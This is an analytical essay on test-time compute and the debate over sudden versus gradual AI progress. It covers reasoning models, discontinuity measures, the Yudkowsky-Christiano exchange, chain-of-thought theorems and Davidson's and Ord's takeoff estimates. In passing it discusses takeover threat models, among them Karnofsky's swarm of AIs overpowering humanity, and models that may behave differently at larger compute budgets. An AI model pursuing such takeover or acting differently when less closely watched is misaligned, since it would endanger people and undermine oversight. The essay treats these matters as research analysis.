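# Deliberation as a Dial: Test-Time Compute and the Case for Sudden AI Progress

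## What test-time compute is and what counts as a jump

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network and adjusts the weights until the output is good. Afterwards, people ask the model questions, and chips do some arithmetic for each token of the answer. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer one question, or do one task, after training. Much of the literature calls it "inference compute".

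Until late 2024, few people outside the field had reason to think about test-time compute, because the cost of an answer depended mostly on the length of the question and the answer. Developers then released reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards outputs that turn out well. Users can pay for more or less deliberation on the same question. This matters to an older dispute about the future of AI, because many people believed that neural networks lacked deliberate reasoning, and some of them expected abilities to jump once somebody supplied it.

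Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) divides a model's life into pre-training (learning to predict the next token of a huge body of text), post-training (further shaping, including reinforcement learning) and deployment. Scaling up pre-training tenfold raises the cost of everything the model later does, including answering easy questions. Test-time compute, which is used during deployment, goes up only where somebody wants it to. A user can use 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on a question that needs no thought.

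### Three ways to spend more on one question

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to have the model write a longer chain of steps. The units of text a model writes while working towards an answer are called thinking tokens, and their number is the usual measure of how long it deliberates. The model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, which then becomes part of the input for the next, so writing out intermediate results gives the model both more computation and something to check. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of thinking tokens per answer. Users of OpenAI's models see at most a summary of this text, but they pay for all of it at the price of ordinary output. In the guide's example usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were thinking tokens.

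Another way to use more test-time compute is to let the model attempt the question many times and choose among the attempts. Answers vary from run to run because the software picks each token partly at random. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports its scores on the AIME, a fifteen-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74%. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a separately trained scoring program to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The last two scores used different selection methods, so they don't belong on a single curve of score against number of attempts.

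Choosing better among a model's answers can raise its score substantially. OpenAI entered a version of o1, with extra training in programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points when software picked the 50 from a larger pool, partly by running test cases. OpenAI estimates that 50 random picks would have scored 156. Outside the contest rules, with 10,000 submissions allowed, the model scored 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold. It needed no selection strategy in that run because the contest's grader identified the best submissions.

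Running the model as an agent, in a loop with tools, uses the most test-time compute. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the model continues from the result, perhaps for hours. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide to the Claude models, recommends the second-highest effort setting for coding and agent tasks that last more than 30 minutes, with token budgets in the millions. That is roughly a hundred times the upper end of OpenAI's range for a single answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a model that delegates parts of its work to subagents running in parallel, so the number of tokens used on a task can multiply while the elapsed time hardly changes.

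### The dial in current products

Most users encounter test-time compute as a menu of effort levels. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists five for Claude: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. At low, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, and at max it has no limit on how long it thinks. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, and most other Claude models default to high. In the Claude app, the menu is beside the send button. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as the company's most capable model, has settings with the same five names, and some of OpenAI's smaller models add a sixth, "none". Developers can change a GPT-6 model's setting mid-conversation, raising it for a hard step and lowering it for a routine one.

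Effort settings are slightly less precise than the word "dial" suggests. Anthropic calls effort soft guidance. It influences how much the model thinks and how many tool calls it makes, but at every level the number of tokens still varies from request to request. Only a separate cap on total output is a hard limit. "High" on one company's product therefore has no fixed relation to "high" on another's, and a useful comparison has to count tokens or money. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic advised that the top setting, max, added significant cost on most workloads for relatively small gains in quality, and led to overthinking on some tasks. The budget beyond which more test-time compute adds little or nothing is called a plateau, and it depends on both the task and the model.

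### The logarithmic axis and the o1 chart

Charts of score against test-time compute nearly always use a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each factor of ten (an order of magnitude) takes up the same width. The invented numbers below show why.

| Spending on the question | Factors of ten above the start | Score | Extra spending for the last ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | – |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 9 |
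| 100 | 2 | 60% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 70% | 900 |

On an ordinary axis from 0 to 1,000, the first three rows would crowd into the leftmost tenth of the chart, and the curve would shoot up and then almost flatten. On a logarithmic axis the four points lie on a straight line. In symbols, with $C$ for spending and $S$ for the score in per cent,

$$S = 40 + 10\log_{10} C,$$

so that a doubling of the budget adds about three points wherever one starts. This pattern has the name log-linear returns: each tenfold rise in spending adds about the same number of points.

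Such a line shows steady gains, but each ten-point gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The line doesn't show how quickly those gains will come. The hypothetical model gains ten points a year if compute budgets grow tenfold every year, but if budgets stay the same, scores won't improve until somebody trains a better model.

OpenAI made this public on 12 September 2024, when it announced o1 with two scatter plots of accuracy on the AIME against computation, on a logarithmic scale. The left plot varies the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the right plot varies the computation used for answering. Accuracy rises in both, and OpenAI wrote in the caption that o1's performance improves "smoothly" with each kind of compute. Both plots record accuracy with a single attempt per problem, so the right one shows the effect of longer thinking without voting. The plots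 cover one model on one exam, and the company selling the model did the measuring. The headline scores in the announcement come from the highest test-time setting unless OpenAI notes otherwise.

Researchers had measured tradeoffs between training compute and test-time compute before 2024, and Forethought cites work from 2021 and 2023. Then in 2024, a leading company presented thinking time as something to scale alongside training, and put a model that used it, o1, into ChatGPT. The company's announcement reported that o1 scored far higher than its predecessor GPT-4o on the AIME, which is one reason people began to ask whether a jump had happened.

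### Measuring a jump in years

To answer that, one needs a definition of "jump" that doesn't depend on how surprised people were. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) supplies one. AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. A discontinuity in its sense is an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the earlier trend would lead one to expect, and its size is the number of years of past progress that the same improvement would have taken. If the last record was $y_0$ in year $t_0$, progress had been running at $r$ units a year, and a new record $y_1$ arrives in year $t_1$, then

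$$\text{size in years} = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0).$$

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) gives an example in which the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, the trend was two units a year, and a new development reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Because they took only five years, the discontinuity is 95 years.

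The hard part is $r$, because it depends on how one extends the old trend. The 1850s steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if one assumes exponential growth in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits the accelerating curve that warships of the period seem to have followed.

AI Impacts illustrates its definition with computer chess. Ratings of the best programs had risen regularly for decades, then jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress. A later AI Impacts page, *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts the jump at four years, dates it to 2008, and attributes part of it to hardware. The Swedish association that compiles the ratings had moved some programs to a faster computer at about the time a strong new program took the lead, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. A faster processor lets a chess program examine more positions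 in the same time, so part of the most visible jump in the record of computer chess probably came from an increase in test-time compute.

Larger jumps are uncommon. In 2018 AI Impacts judged that advances worth more than about ten years of past progress "seem to be rare" on measures that people naturally care about, and it had verified around five. This excludes the trivial case in which a measure goes from zero to something. The later investigation found more: 20 of 38 technological trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons, produced clear jumps of more than a century. But the group had picked those trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, and it treats the result as a loose upper bound. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found discontinuities "more common than I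 thought previously (though still not that common)". Clear jumps of more than a century occurred about once per trend per thousand years.

Only two of the 38 trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in error rates, although that trend covered only two years.

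Applying this yardstick to reasoning models requires caution for two reasons. First, ten years is a very long time in AI, so an advance worth two years of past progress would count as small for AI Impacts but could still disrupt people's plans. Second, the size of a jump depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were some 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight but not clearly ahead in cost-effectiveness. The same ambiguity arises with a model whose test-time compute can be turned up, since a developer who spends a thousand times the usual budget may set a record for the best score at any price without improving the best score at a fixed price.

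### Step, slope and speed

People who call progress "sudden" may mean different things. A step is a rise in level far above the trend, which is what AI Impacts measures. It need not lead to further progress. After the Great Eastern, shipbuilders apparently took forty years to build a larger ship. A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before the first jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series.

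Steps and changes of slope often come together. The highest known temperature for superconductivity, the ability to carry current without resistance, jumped in 1987 by 140 years' worth of progress at the previous rate, then rose about fourteen times as fast as before. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a step is a sign that more fast progress is coming.

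Progress can be smooth and still extremely fast. AI Impacts points out that when AI helps to improve AI, each advance would come only a little faster than the last. That is not strictly a discontinuity, but the growth could look much like one to the people living through it. So a gradual takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, might take only a few years. It would still be gradual because somewhat weaker systems would come first, giving people a chance to see what those can do.

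### The question and three views

Users can now buy more or less deliberation, and people disagree about whether this makes a sudden advance in AI more or less likely. The missing-piece argument is that a system lacking one necessary ability stays weak until somebody adds it and then improves abruptly, and that deliberation was, or in part still is, that ability. Gradualists reply that because deliberation comes in quantities, each new ability appears first in a weak or very expensive form, so progress stays continuous. A third group thinks that anyone who suddenly pays for far more deliberation than usual could get a large gain without training a new model.

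## The view that deliberation is a missing piece

People made the missing-piece argument long before anyone sold a reasoning model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote in 2008 that general intelligence looks like a machine that becomes "far more powerful once the last gear is added". He was then debating the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world gradually, over decades. In its general form the argument goes like this:

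1. Useful intelligence needs several abilities that complement one another, such as knowledge, memory, planning and checking one's own work.
2. A system that lacks one of these abilities performs poorly, however good it is at the rest.
3. Developers can keep improving the rest in the meantime, and the improvement barely shows.
4. Supplying the last ability therefore releases all of that strength at once.

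A toy formula helps to test the logic. Rate a system's knowledge, language and deliberation from 0 to 100, and suppose that its usefulness equals the lowest rating:

$$U = \min(K, L, D).$$

A system with $K = 80$, $L = 90$ and $D = 5$ has a usefulness of 5. Raising $D$ to 80 increases usefulness sixteenfold, to 80, while the average of the three ratings rises only from 58 to 83. But if $D$ rises gradually from 5 to 80 over ten years, so does usefulness. Complementarity explains why the last ability matters so much, but not why it would arrive suddenly. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the ability arrives all at once, or nearly so, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

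The wiki entry *Missing gear for intelligence* distinguishes a missing gear, which can be a small part whose absence stalls everything else, from a "secret sauce", which is a big conceptual breakthrough. It quotes Yudkowsky's point that removing "a few simple gears that are 2% of a machine's mass" can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. His example is feral children, who have human brains but lack what other people would have taught them. The entry also includes Wei Dai's argument that John von Neumann's brain must have had nearly the same architecture as an ordinary professor's, so a few design tweaks might separate a good AI from an extraordinary one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the metaphor doesn't fully fit evolution. The last change "can't literally be" a missing gear, because that would require an otherwise finished machine with a gap in it, and every ancestor of ours had to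 work as it was.

### Christiano's slightly worse version

In the best-known reply, *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, so the transformation would begin before the AI that Yudkowsky worries about exists. Christiano added that developers will give up speed or pay more to get a very useful general ability early, so it will first appear in a weak system.

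Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in a 2021 chat. He accepted that precursors always exist, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the ideas has close to 95% of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in playing strength. He also compared two nuclear piles. In one, each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, and in the other, 1.001 times. After 10,000 generations, the first population has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has grown by about the same factor. Engineers can raise the multiplication factor as smoothly as they like and still get an abrupt effect, which is probably his best point against anyone who thinks that a dial settles the question.

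A commenter on the exchange illustrated Yudkowsky's view with a steam locomotive that lacks its pistons. It moves only as fast as people can push it, perhaps 1 km/h, until somebody fits the pistons and it accelerates to 100 km/h. Christiano asks when the locomotive will travel at 20 km/h, and Yudkowsky answers that it will do so on its way to 100. The history of steam power doesn't fit this picture well. The first steam engines were inefficient pumps, and engineers needed a series of better designs, from Savery's to Newcomen's to Watt's, before an engine could move its own weight. Hardly anyone has ever had a locomotive that was finished except for its pistons, because people don't perfect the other parts of a machine that doesn't run.

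Evolution may be an exception. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human. The first quadrupling changed little, and the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company whose sales shoot up when it finally sets up a sales department, but only because its chief executive had ignored an obvious way to make money for years. AI companies want useful products, so they should find such gains early.

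Yudkowsky replied that humans are general. Evolution shaped the human brain for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet with some added knowledge the same brain could build nuclear plants, so there must be designs where a small change adds a very wide range of abilities. This argument establishes that such designs exist, but it is weak evidence about whether a company trying to make useful AI would find one suddenly. The essay concludes that the chimpanzee analogy deserves little weight.

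### One algorithm and uneven skills

AI Impacts examined two arguments closely related to the missing-piece argument, one of which it calls "one algorithm". If intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers may find it in a few steps, perhaps one, and because intelligence is so valuable, that step would be a huge advance. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly, which is some reason to think it is simple. Some people also suspect that the mental moves needed for Go cover a large class of intellectual work. AI Impacts answers that discontinuities are rare even though society has invented many simple things. It would change its mind if somebody showed both that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

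The argument also depends on whether researchers already have the algorithm. If they do, they mostly need to gather enough hardware, which people usually expect to bring continuous progress. Someone who thinks deliberation was the last part of the algorithm should expect one jump when it arrived, followed by progress at roughly the pace of spending on chips.

The other related argument, "uneven skills", is that a machine must reach a minimum standard on every skill a job needs before it can replace a person, and by then it will far exceed people on some of those skills. For example, self-driving cars that are safe enough for all conditions might be much better than humans at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would jump when the cars became common. AI Impacts replies that the same should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet such replacements are common and large jumps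 are rare. People can also work with a machine that has only some of the skills, as drivers already do with computer navigation.

The reply works well for much of what chatbots did before reasoning models. Users supplied the deliberation themselves by splitting a problem into parts, asking for one part at a time and checking the results, so they could benefit from the model's knowledge while it was still bad at planning. But AI Impacts concedes that the reply doesn't cover every skill, because a human driver can't make use of the speed of a computer that drives unsafely. A person also can't supply deliberation in a task that takes thousands of quick steps, and there the last missing ability could still make a model much more useful all at once.

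### What written steps provably add

Theorems support one version of the missing-piece view. A transformer, the network design behind today's language models, sends its input through a fixed stack of layers in what is called a forward pass. Each layer works on all positions of the input in parallel. But the network can't carry out a long chain of operations in one pass if each operation needs the previous result, because the number of layers limits the length of the chain.

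Finding a ball hidden under one of five cups after a list of shuffles requires combining all the shuffles in order. Combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs, saves time, but the number of rounds still grows with the list, from 10 for 1,024 shuffles to 20 for about a million. A network with a fixed number of layers will have too few for a long enough list, unless there is a shortcut that nobody has found.

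Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows, the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length, and a gate may take a majority vote of any number of inputs. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked what changes when the model may write intermediate tokens and read them back. They proved that a transformer with $t$ written steps can imitate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each token records what the machine did at that moment, and the network looks back over the records to work out the next move. The gain depends on how the number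 of steps grows with the input length $n$:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more, and no known reasoning problem where the steps help |
| About $n$ | Everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, including the cups |
| A power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

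Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* by simulating a circuit. They proved that $T$ written steps let a transformer of fixed depth compute whatever a circuit of $T$ gates can. For each gate, the network looks up the gate's two inputs among the earlier tokens, calculates the output and writes it down. The next forward pass can then use that output and all of the network's layers. Their proof also shows why a very short chain adds nothing. Ten yes-or-no tokens have only 1,024 possible contents, so a parallel circuit can try them all at once, but a thousand such tokens have far too many.

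They then trained small transformers from scratch on a version of the cups problem. Models that wrote out the intermediate positions solved the task, while those that didn't mostly stayed at about 20%, the score from guessing among five answers. The models that failed had also learned to predict the intermediate results during training, but they couldn't read them back, so they didn't fail for lack of information.

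These theorems depend on assumptions that matter for the wider argument. Most complexity theorists believe that the cups problem lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Li and colleagues avoid relying on this conjecture only for networks whose numbers have a fixed count of digits, and such networks can't compute whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. The positive results of Merrill and Sabharwal assume slightly non-standard network parts. All of the limits apply to inputs that grow without end while the depth stays fixed, whereas real models have dozens of layers and get short questions.

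Chen, Peng and Wu proved a related theorem in 2024 that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that for a 28-layer model, the theorem guarantees failure only when the number of tokens in the prompt itself has about 10³⁴ digits, which is far longer than any real prompt. He therefore used the theorem as a source of hypotheses and tested three ordinary chat models with 7 to 32 billion weights, none of them a reasoning model. Each was tested both answering almost immediately and answering after writing up to 2,048 tokens. Written steps added 54 to 68 points on two sets of mathematics problems, but only 0 to 5 on knowledge and school-science questions.

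This is a single-author preprint on small models, and chat models are used to writing out mathematics, so forcing a short answer may understate what they can do in one pass. Kurtulush also cites an older result that largely answers this concern, from the paper that introduced one of the mathematics tests. When a model was trained specifically to answer without steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Both findings fit the theory, in that steps help where the work is serial and do little where the model mostly has to recall a fact.

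### From the theorems to a jump

For a single list of 1,000 shuffles, deliberation does look like a missing piece, because the model guesses without steps and can succeed with about 1,000. But Merrill and Sabharwal describe the number of steps as a resource "akin to time or space", and a model can have more or less of it. A model allowed 100 steps can follow about 100 shuffles, and one allowed 200 can follow about 200. Each problem therefore has a threshold, which supports the missing-piece view. Over a collection of problems of different lengths, performance rises gradually as steps are added, which supports the view of deliberation as a dial.

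Depth also comes in degrees, so a developer can add some serial computation by building a deeper model. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) compares written steps with repeated passes through the same layers. About $\log n$ repetitions let a transformer solve important problems that probably lie outside TC⁰, while $\log n$ written steps don't. Widening the network instead is impractical, because the width would probably have to grow faster than any power of the input length. In Kurtulush's test, a 64-layer model solved 40% of the school-level word problems with almost no room for steps and a related 28-layer model solved 23%, although the two also differ in size. Models that answered at once already had some ability to chain operations, which counts against the view that deliberation was simply absent.

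The dates also fit this view poorly. Researchers had models write intermediate steps in 2021, and by 2022 an instruction such as "let's think step by step" was enough to prompt them. If written steps were the missing piece, developers added it early, in the slightly worse version that Christiano described.

A defender of this view today has to argue that the missing piece is the ability to use a long chain of thought well, which includes noticing mistakes, dropping approaches that aren't working, and keeping track of the goal over thousands of tokens. The theorems are compatible with this, since Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that suitable weights exist and warn that training may not find them. They named reinforcement learning as one possible way to help models use written steps better, and OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. On this account, more test-time compute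 helps only after a model has gained the ability through training, which would also explain why no amount of it lets GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, solve contest mathematics.

Some direct evidence suggests that length alone isn't deliberation. Li and colleagues recount a 2022 experiment in which a model was prompted to write a row of dots as long as a worked solution before answering. It did no better than when it answered at once. Kurtulush found that writing out steps on programming problems lowered the smallest model's score by 29 points and raised the largest model's by 23, under the same instructions and token limits. That fits the idea that a model must first be able to use the steps. But without steps, the smallest model oddly beat the largest, 74% to 62%, so the token limit on direct answers may have distorted the comparison.

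A smooth curve of score against thinking tokens doesn't refute this version of the view, because the curve is measured on a model that already has the ability. Testing the view requires comparing a model trained to have the ability with one that wasn't, at the same test-time compute. The view predicts a large gap between their scores, whether or not o1's training produced one. Anyone who expects a further jump must also believe that some ability is still missing and that training will supply it without weaker versions appearing first.

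## The view that deliberation is a quantity and keeps progress gradual

Anyone who calls deliberation a missing piece has to explain why it would arrive all at once. Gradualists point out that users already buy deliberation by the token, and they expect this to make the arrival of very capable AI more gradual.

### A large budget as a preview

Within weeks of o1's release in September 2024, people who follow AI safety were arguing online about whether its curves implied a slower takeoff. The case for "yes" starts from a simple recipe. To learn what a successor trained with 100 times as much compute will be able to do, give today's model 100 times the usual test-time compute. Write $A(M, c)$ for the ability of model $M$ at some task with a budget of $c$. The recipe works if

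$$A(M_{\text{today}}, 100c) \ge A(M_{\text{next}}, c),$$

because then a task that defeats today's model on the large budget will also defeat the next model on an ordinary one.

A preview would matter for safety because developers usually train a model first and teach it to refuse dangerous requests afterwards, so a new model at first has unknown abilities and no restraint. With a preview, they would first encounter an ability such as designing a biological weapon in a model that already has its safety training. They could also raise the compute budget in steps, so dangerous abilities would appear a few at a time. Defenders of the idea claim that this is much safer than asking a larger, untested model the same question, though not that it is completely safe.

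A sceptic asked how anyone could run such a test without creating the danger it was testing for. Defenders answered that the model only has to write a design, which people can then check in simulation. That works for weapons, but less well for an ability like breaking into computers, where trying is nearly the same as doing. A model that behaves well on an ordinary compute budget may also behave differently on one a hundred times larger.

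The recipe clearly fails for some pairs of models, such as GPT-2 and any model that can solve contest mathematics. Defenders reply that a model of GPT-2's size might do far better if it were trained to use long chains of thought. One critic put the chance below 5% that reinforcement learning, with less than half of GPT-2's original training compute, would bring it to the level of GPT-4. Either way, the inequality is plausible only between models that have learned to use long budgets in much the same way. A gain from a new kind of training would not show up in a preview, and someone who believes in a missing piece would expect the jump to come from that kind of gain.

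Even between similar models, 100 may be the wrong multiplier. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) estimates that using ten times as much test-time compute improves performance as much as using three to ten times as much pre-training compute. He also estimates that the gains often flatten after a few orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute would then preview a model trained on 10 to 100 times the compute.

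A weak thinker may also never solve a problem, however long it tries. A critic argued that if one person needs a month for a hard problem, a less capable person who has failed for 20 years is unlikely to succeed in 40. Defenders objected that doubling the time is a tiny step on a logarithmic scale, and that the fair question is whether someone who has failed for 100 months would succeed within 10,000. Human experience can't settle that, because 10,000 months is 833 years. But a 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year is 40,000 times as long as a two-hour session, and people do get stuck for whole careers on problems they can't break into easier ones. However, people who stay with one problem for decades tend to be unusually able, so it is hard to separate the effects of time and talent. The analogy makes plateaus plausible but doesn't show where they occur. It also concerns only one long chain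 of thought, not thousands of separate attempts at a problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Another doubt was whether higher test scores translate into the abilities people worry about. More compute may add ten points on a mathematics exam, but nobody knows how many points correspond to being able to design a dangerous nanomachine, for example. A defender replied that such a design is a search problem, with requirements to meet, a huge space of candidates and a model that suggests where to look first. That is a good reason to expect more compute to help, but someone would have to measure how much it helps for each kind of task.

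### Fewer copies on the first day

Many people used to expect human-level AI to arrive suddenly, and AI Impacts listed their argument in 2018 under the label "train vs. test". They argued that training a capable AI takes far more computation than running it, so a developer who had just finished training one would have enough chips to run an enormous number of copies. The world would then go quickly from having no human-level AI to having a great deal of it.

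Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built the same surplus of chips into an economic model of AI progress. He then worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a rough example of his. Suppose that training the first AGI takes $10^{32}$ FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic, spread over four months. Four months is about $10^7$ seconds, so the chips perform about $10^{25}$ FLOP per second. If the developer then uses a tenth of them for AI research, and each copy of the AGI needs $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, the number of copies is

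$$N = \frac{0.1 \times 10^{25}}{10^{16}} = 10^8,$$

or 100 million. Davidson supposes that doubling the efficiency of AI software will by then take 4 million researcher-years, 100 times as much as when he wrote. That many copies could do it within a month.

Ord argues that if a developer reaches the same ability by spending 100 times as much test-time compute on each task, each copy occupies 100 times as many chips. The developer can then take on only 1% as many tasks on the first day as it could with an equally capable model whose ability came from pre-training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used for training could run "millions" of copies, and 1% of that is tens of thousands. Applying Ord's multiplier to Davidson's example gives the following.

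| Compute per copy (FLOP per second) | Copies | Time to double software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 100 million | about two weeks |
| $10^{17}$ | 10 million | about five months |
| $10^{18}$ | 1 million | four years |

The last column divides 4 million researcher-years by the number of copies, which assumes that a million researchers would never get in one another's way. Human researchers were doubling software efficiency about every two years when Davidson wrote, so a hundredfold rise in compute per copy turns an explosion into progress slower than the existing pace. The argument shrinks the burst a great deal but does not remove it. The multiplier of 100 is Ord's illustration, not a measurement, and a million copies would still be 50 times the 20,000 high-quality researchers whom Davidson assumes work on AI software. Better software would also reduce the compute each copy needs.

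Ord adds in a footnote that it may be better to imagine slower copies than fewer copies. Amodei thinks AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A system that needed 100 times as much computation for the same result would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. The amount of work per day would fall by the same factor whether the copies were slower or fewer.

Holden Karnofsky described a well-known scenario in which a swarm of human-level AIs could overpower humanity by thinking faster and coordinating better. It depends on somebody being able to run a great many copies soon after building the first. Kidd (2025), in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, argues that models as expensive to run as OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, make such mass deployment less likely, at least in the near term.

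### Expensive before it is cheap

Fewer copies per chip also means a higher price per task. Ord thinks that under the old pattern, the first human-level systems might have cost much less than human labour. Their owners could have deployed them at a large profit, spent it on chips to run more copies, and earned still more. But using ten times as much test-time compute can raise the running cost up to tenfold, so the first such systems may cost more than the people they could replace. In that case, researchers could study them and policymakers could watch them work before they change the economy. Even a very high price wouldn't prevent this research, because a safety team needs only a handful of copies, while transforming the labour market would take millions.

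According to the full text of Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, one could rent a chip in 2023 that performs about $10^{14}$ FLOP per second for a dollar an hour. A common estimate for the human brain is $10^{15}$, so computation on that scale would cost about $10 an hour. Davidson concluded that once AI can do a task, it will probably do it more cheaply than a person, though he allowed in a footnote that the first systems to do a valuable task might be very expensive. Multiplying his $10 by Ord's 100 gives $1,000 an hour, more than almost anyone earns. If the price of a given ability then fell by 90% a year, it would return to $10 in two years. Under these assumptions, human-level AI would exist for perhaps a year or two before it became economic for most work.

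How long that period lasts depends on the job. Ord concedes that "human-level" is a blurry idea when AI is much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, and he suggests asking of each job whether the first system to do it better than a human costs more or less than the wage. The first jobs where AI costs less will be those where the work is scarce and valuable, and AI research is an obvious example. A company that has just built a very clever and very expensive AI will probably use it on its own problems, and $1,000 an hour is cheap if the result is a better model. One participant in the 2024 debate described this route to a fast takeoff, in which a costly system helps to discover a design several orders of magnitude more efficient. A high price delays AI's spread through the general economy more reliably than it delays the use of AI to improve AI.

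### Thinking time as a substitute for training

Davidson defines takeoff length as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the thinking work in the economy, weighted by its value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of it. This begins earlier than takeoff in the usual sense, at AI well below human level. To estimate the length, he asks how much more "effective compute" the second kind of AI needs in training than the first, where effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, though he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. Rising human investment alone would increase effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so that

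$$\text{takeoff length} \approx \frac{4}{0.5} = 8 \text{ years}.$$

When he accounts for partly automated research speeding up further research, the estimate falls to five years. Across 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions, the median is about three years.

Davidson then assumes that a model can make up for less training by thinking longer. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. On his best guesses, there would be enough chips to run about ten trillion AGIs by the time anyone trains one. That is far more than anyone could use well, so a developer could stop training early and use the surplus chips to let the model think longer. Davidson expects this to reduce the size of the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude,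 possibly more, which brings the date of full automation forward by about five years.

It is less clear whether long thinking makes takeoff longer or shorter. If it cuts the training needed for full automation by two orders of magnitude but does nothing for the easier 20% of tasks, the gap between the two requirements in the simple calculation above shrinks from four orders of magnitude to two, and takeoff lasts four years instead of eight. If it cuts both requirements by two orders of magnitude, takeoff still lasts eight years but starts four years sooner. Long thinking would lengthen takeoff only if it helped more with the easier tasks than the harder ones. That is possible, since Ord thinks extra thinking helps most where people can verify the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Davidson ranks the limit on how far thinking can replace training seventh among the assumptions that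 matter for takeoff speed, well behind the size of the gap.

Davidson and Ord describe two uses of the same surplus of chips. In one of Davidson's examples, a developer trains a model with 1% of the compute that AGI requires, then runs it on enough chips for 100 billion AGIs and gets the output of one billion. The developer has the equivalent of 1% as many copies, the same fraction as in Ord's case, but gets AGI-level work years earlier.

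In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected that Davidson's draft model was too cautious because it had this trade switched off, even though the results were very sensitive to it and developers would surely make it. The reviewer's own theoretical analysis allowed the trade only up to about three orders of magnitude.

### A better design

The same reviewer doubted that any model of this kind could account for ideas like chain of thought, which the reviewer called "a qualitative advance over pretrained LMs" that measures of software efficiency can't capture. The reviewer wouldn't have been shocked if another such trick led to AGI within a few years. Participants in the 2024 debate raised a similar objection to the preview argument. They argued that somebody might invent a design that converts compute into ability far better than today's networks, and that no amount of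 extra thinking by today's models would show what that design could do.

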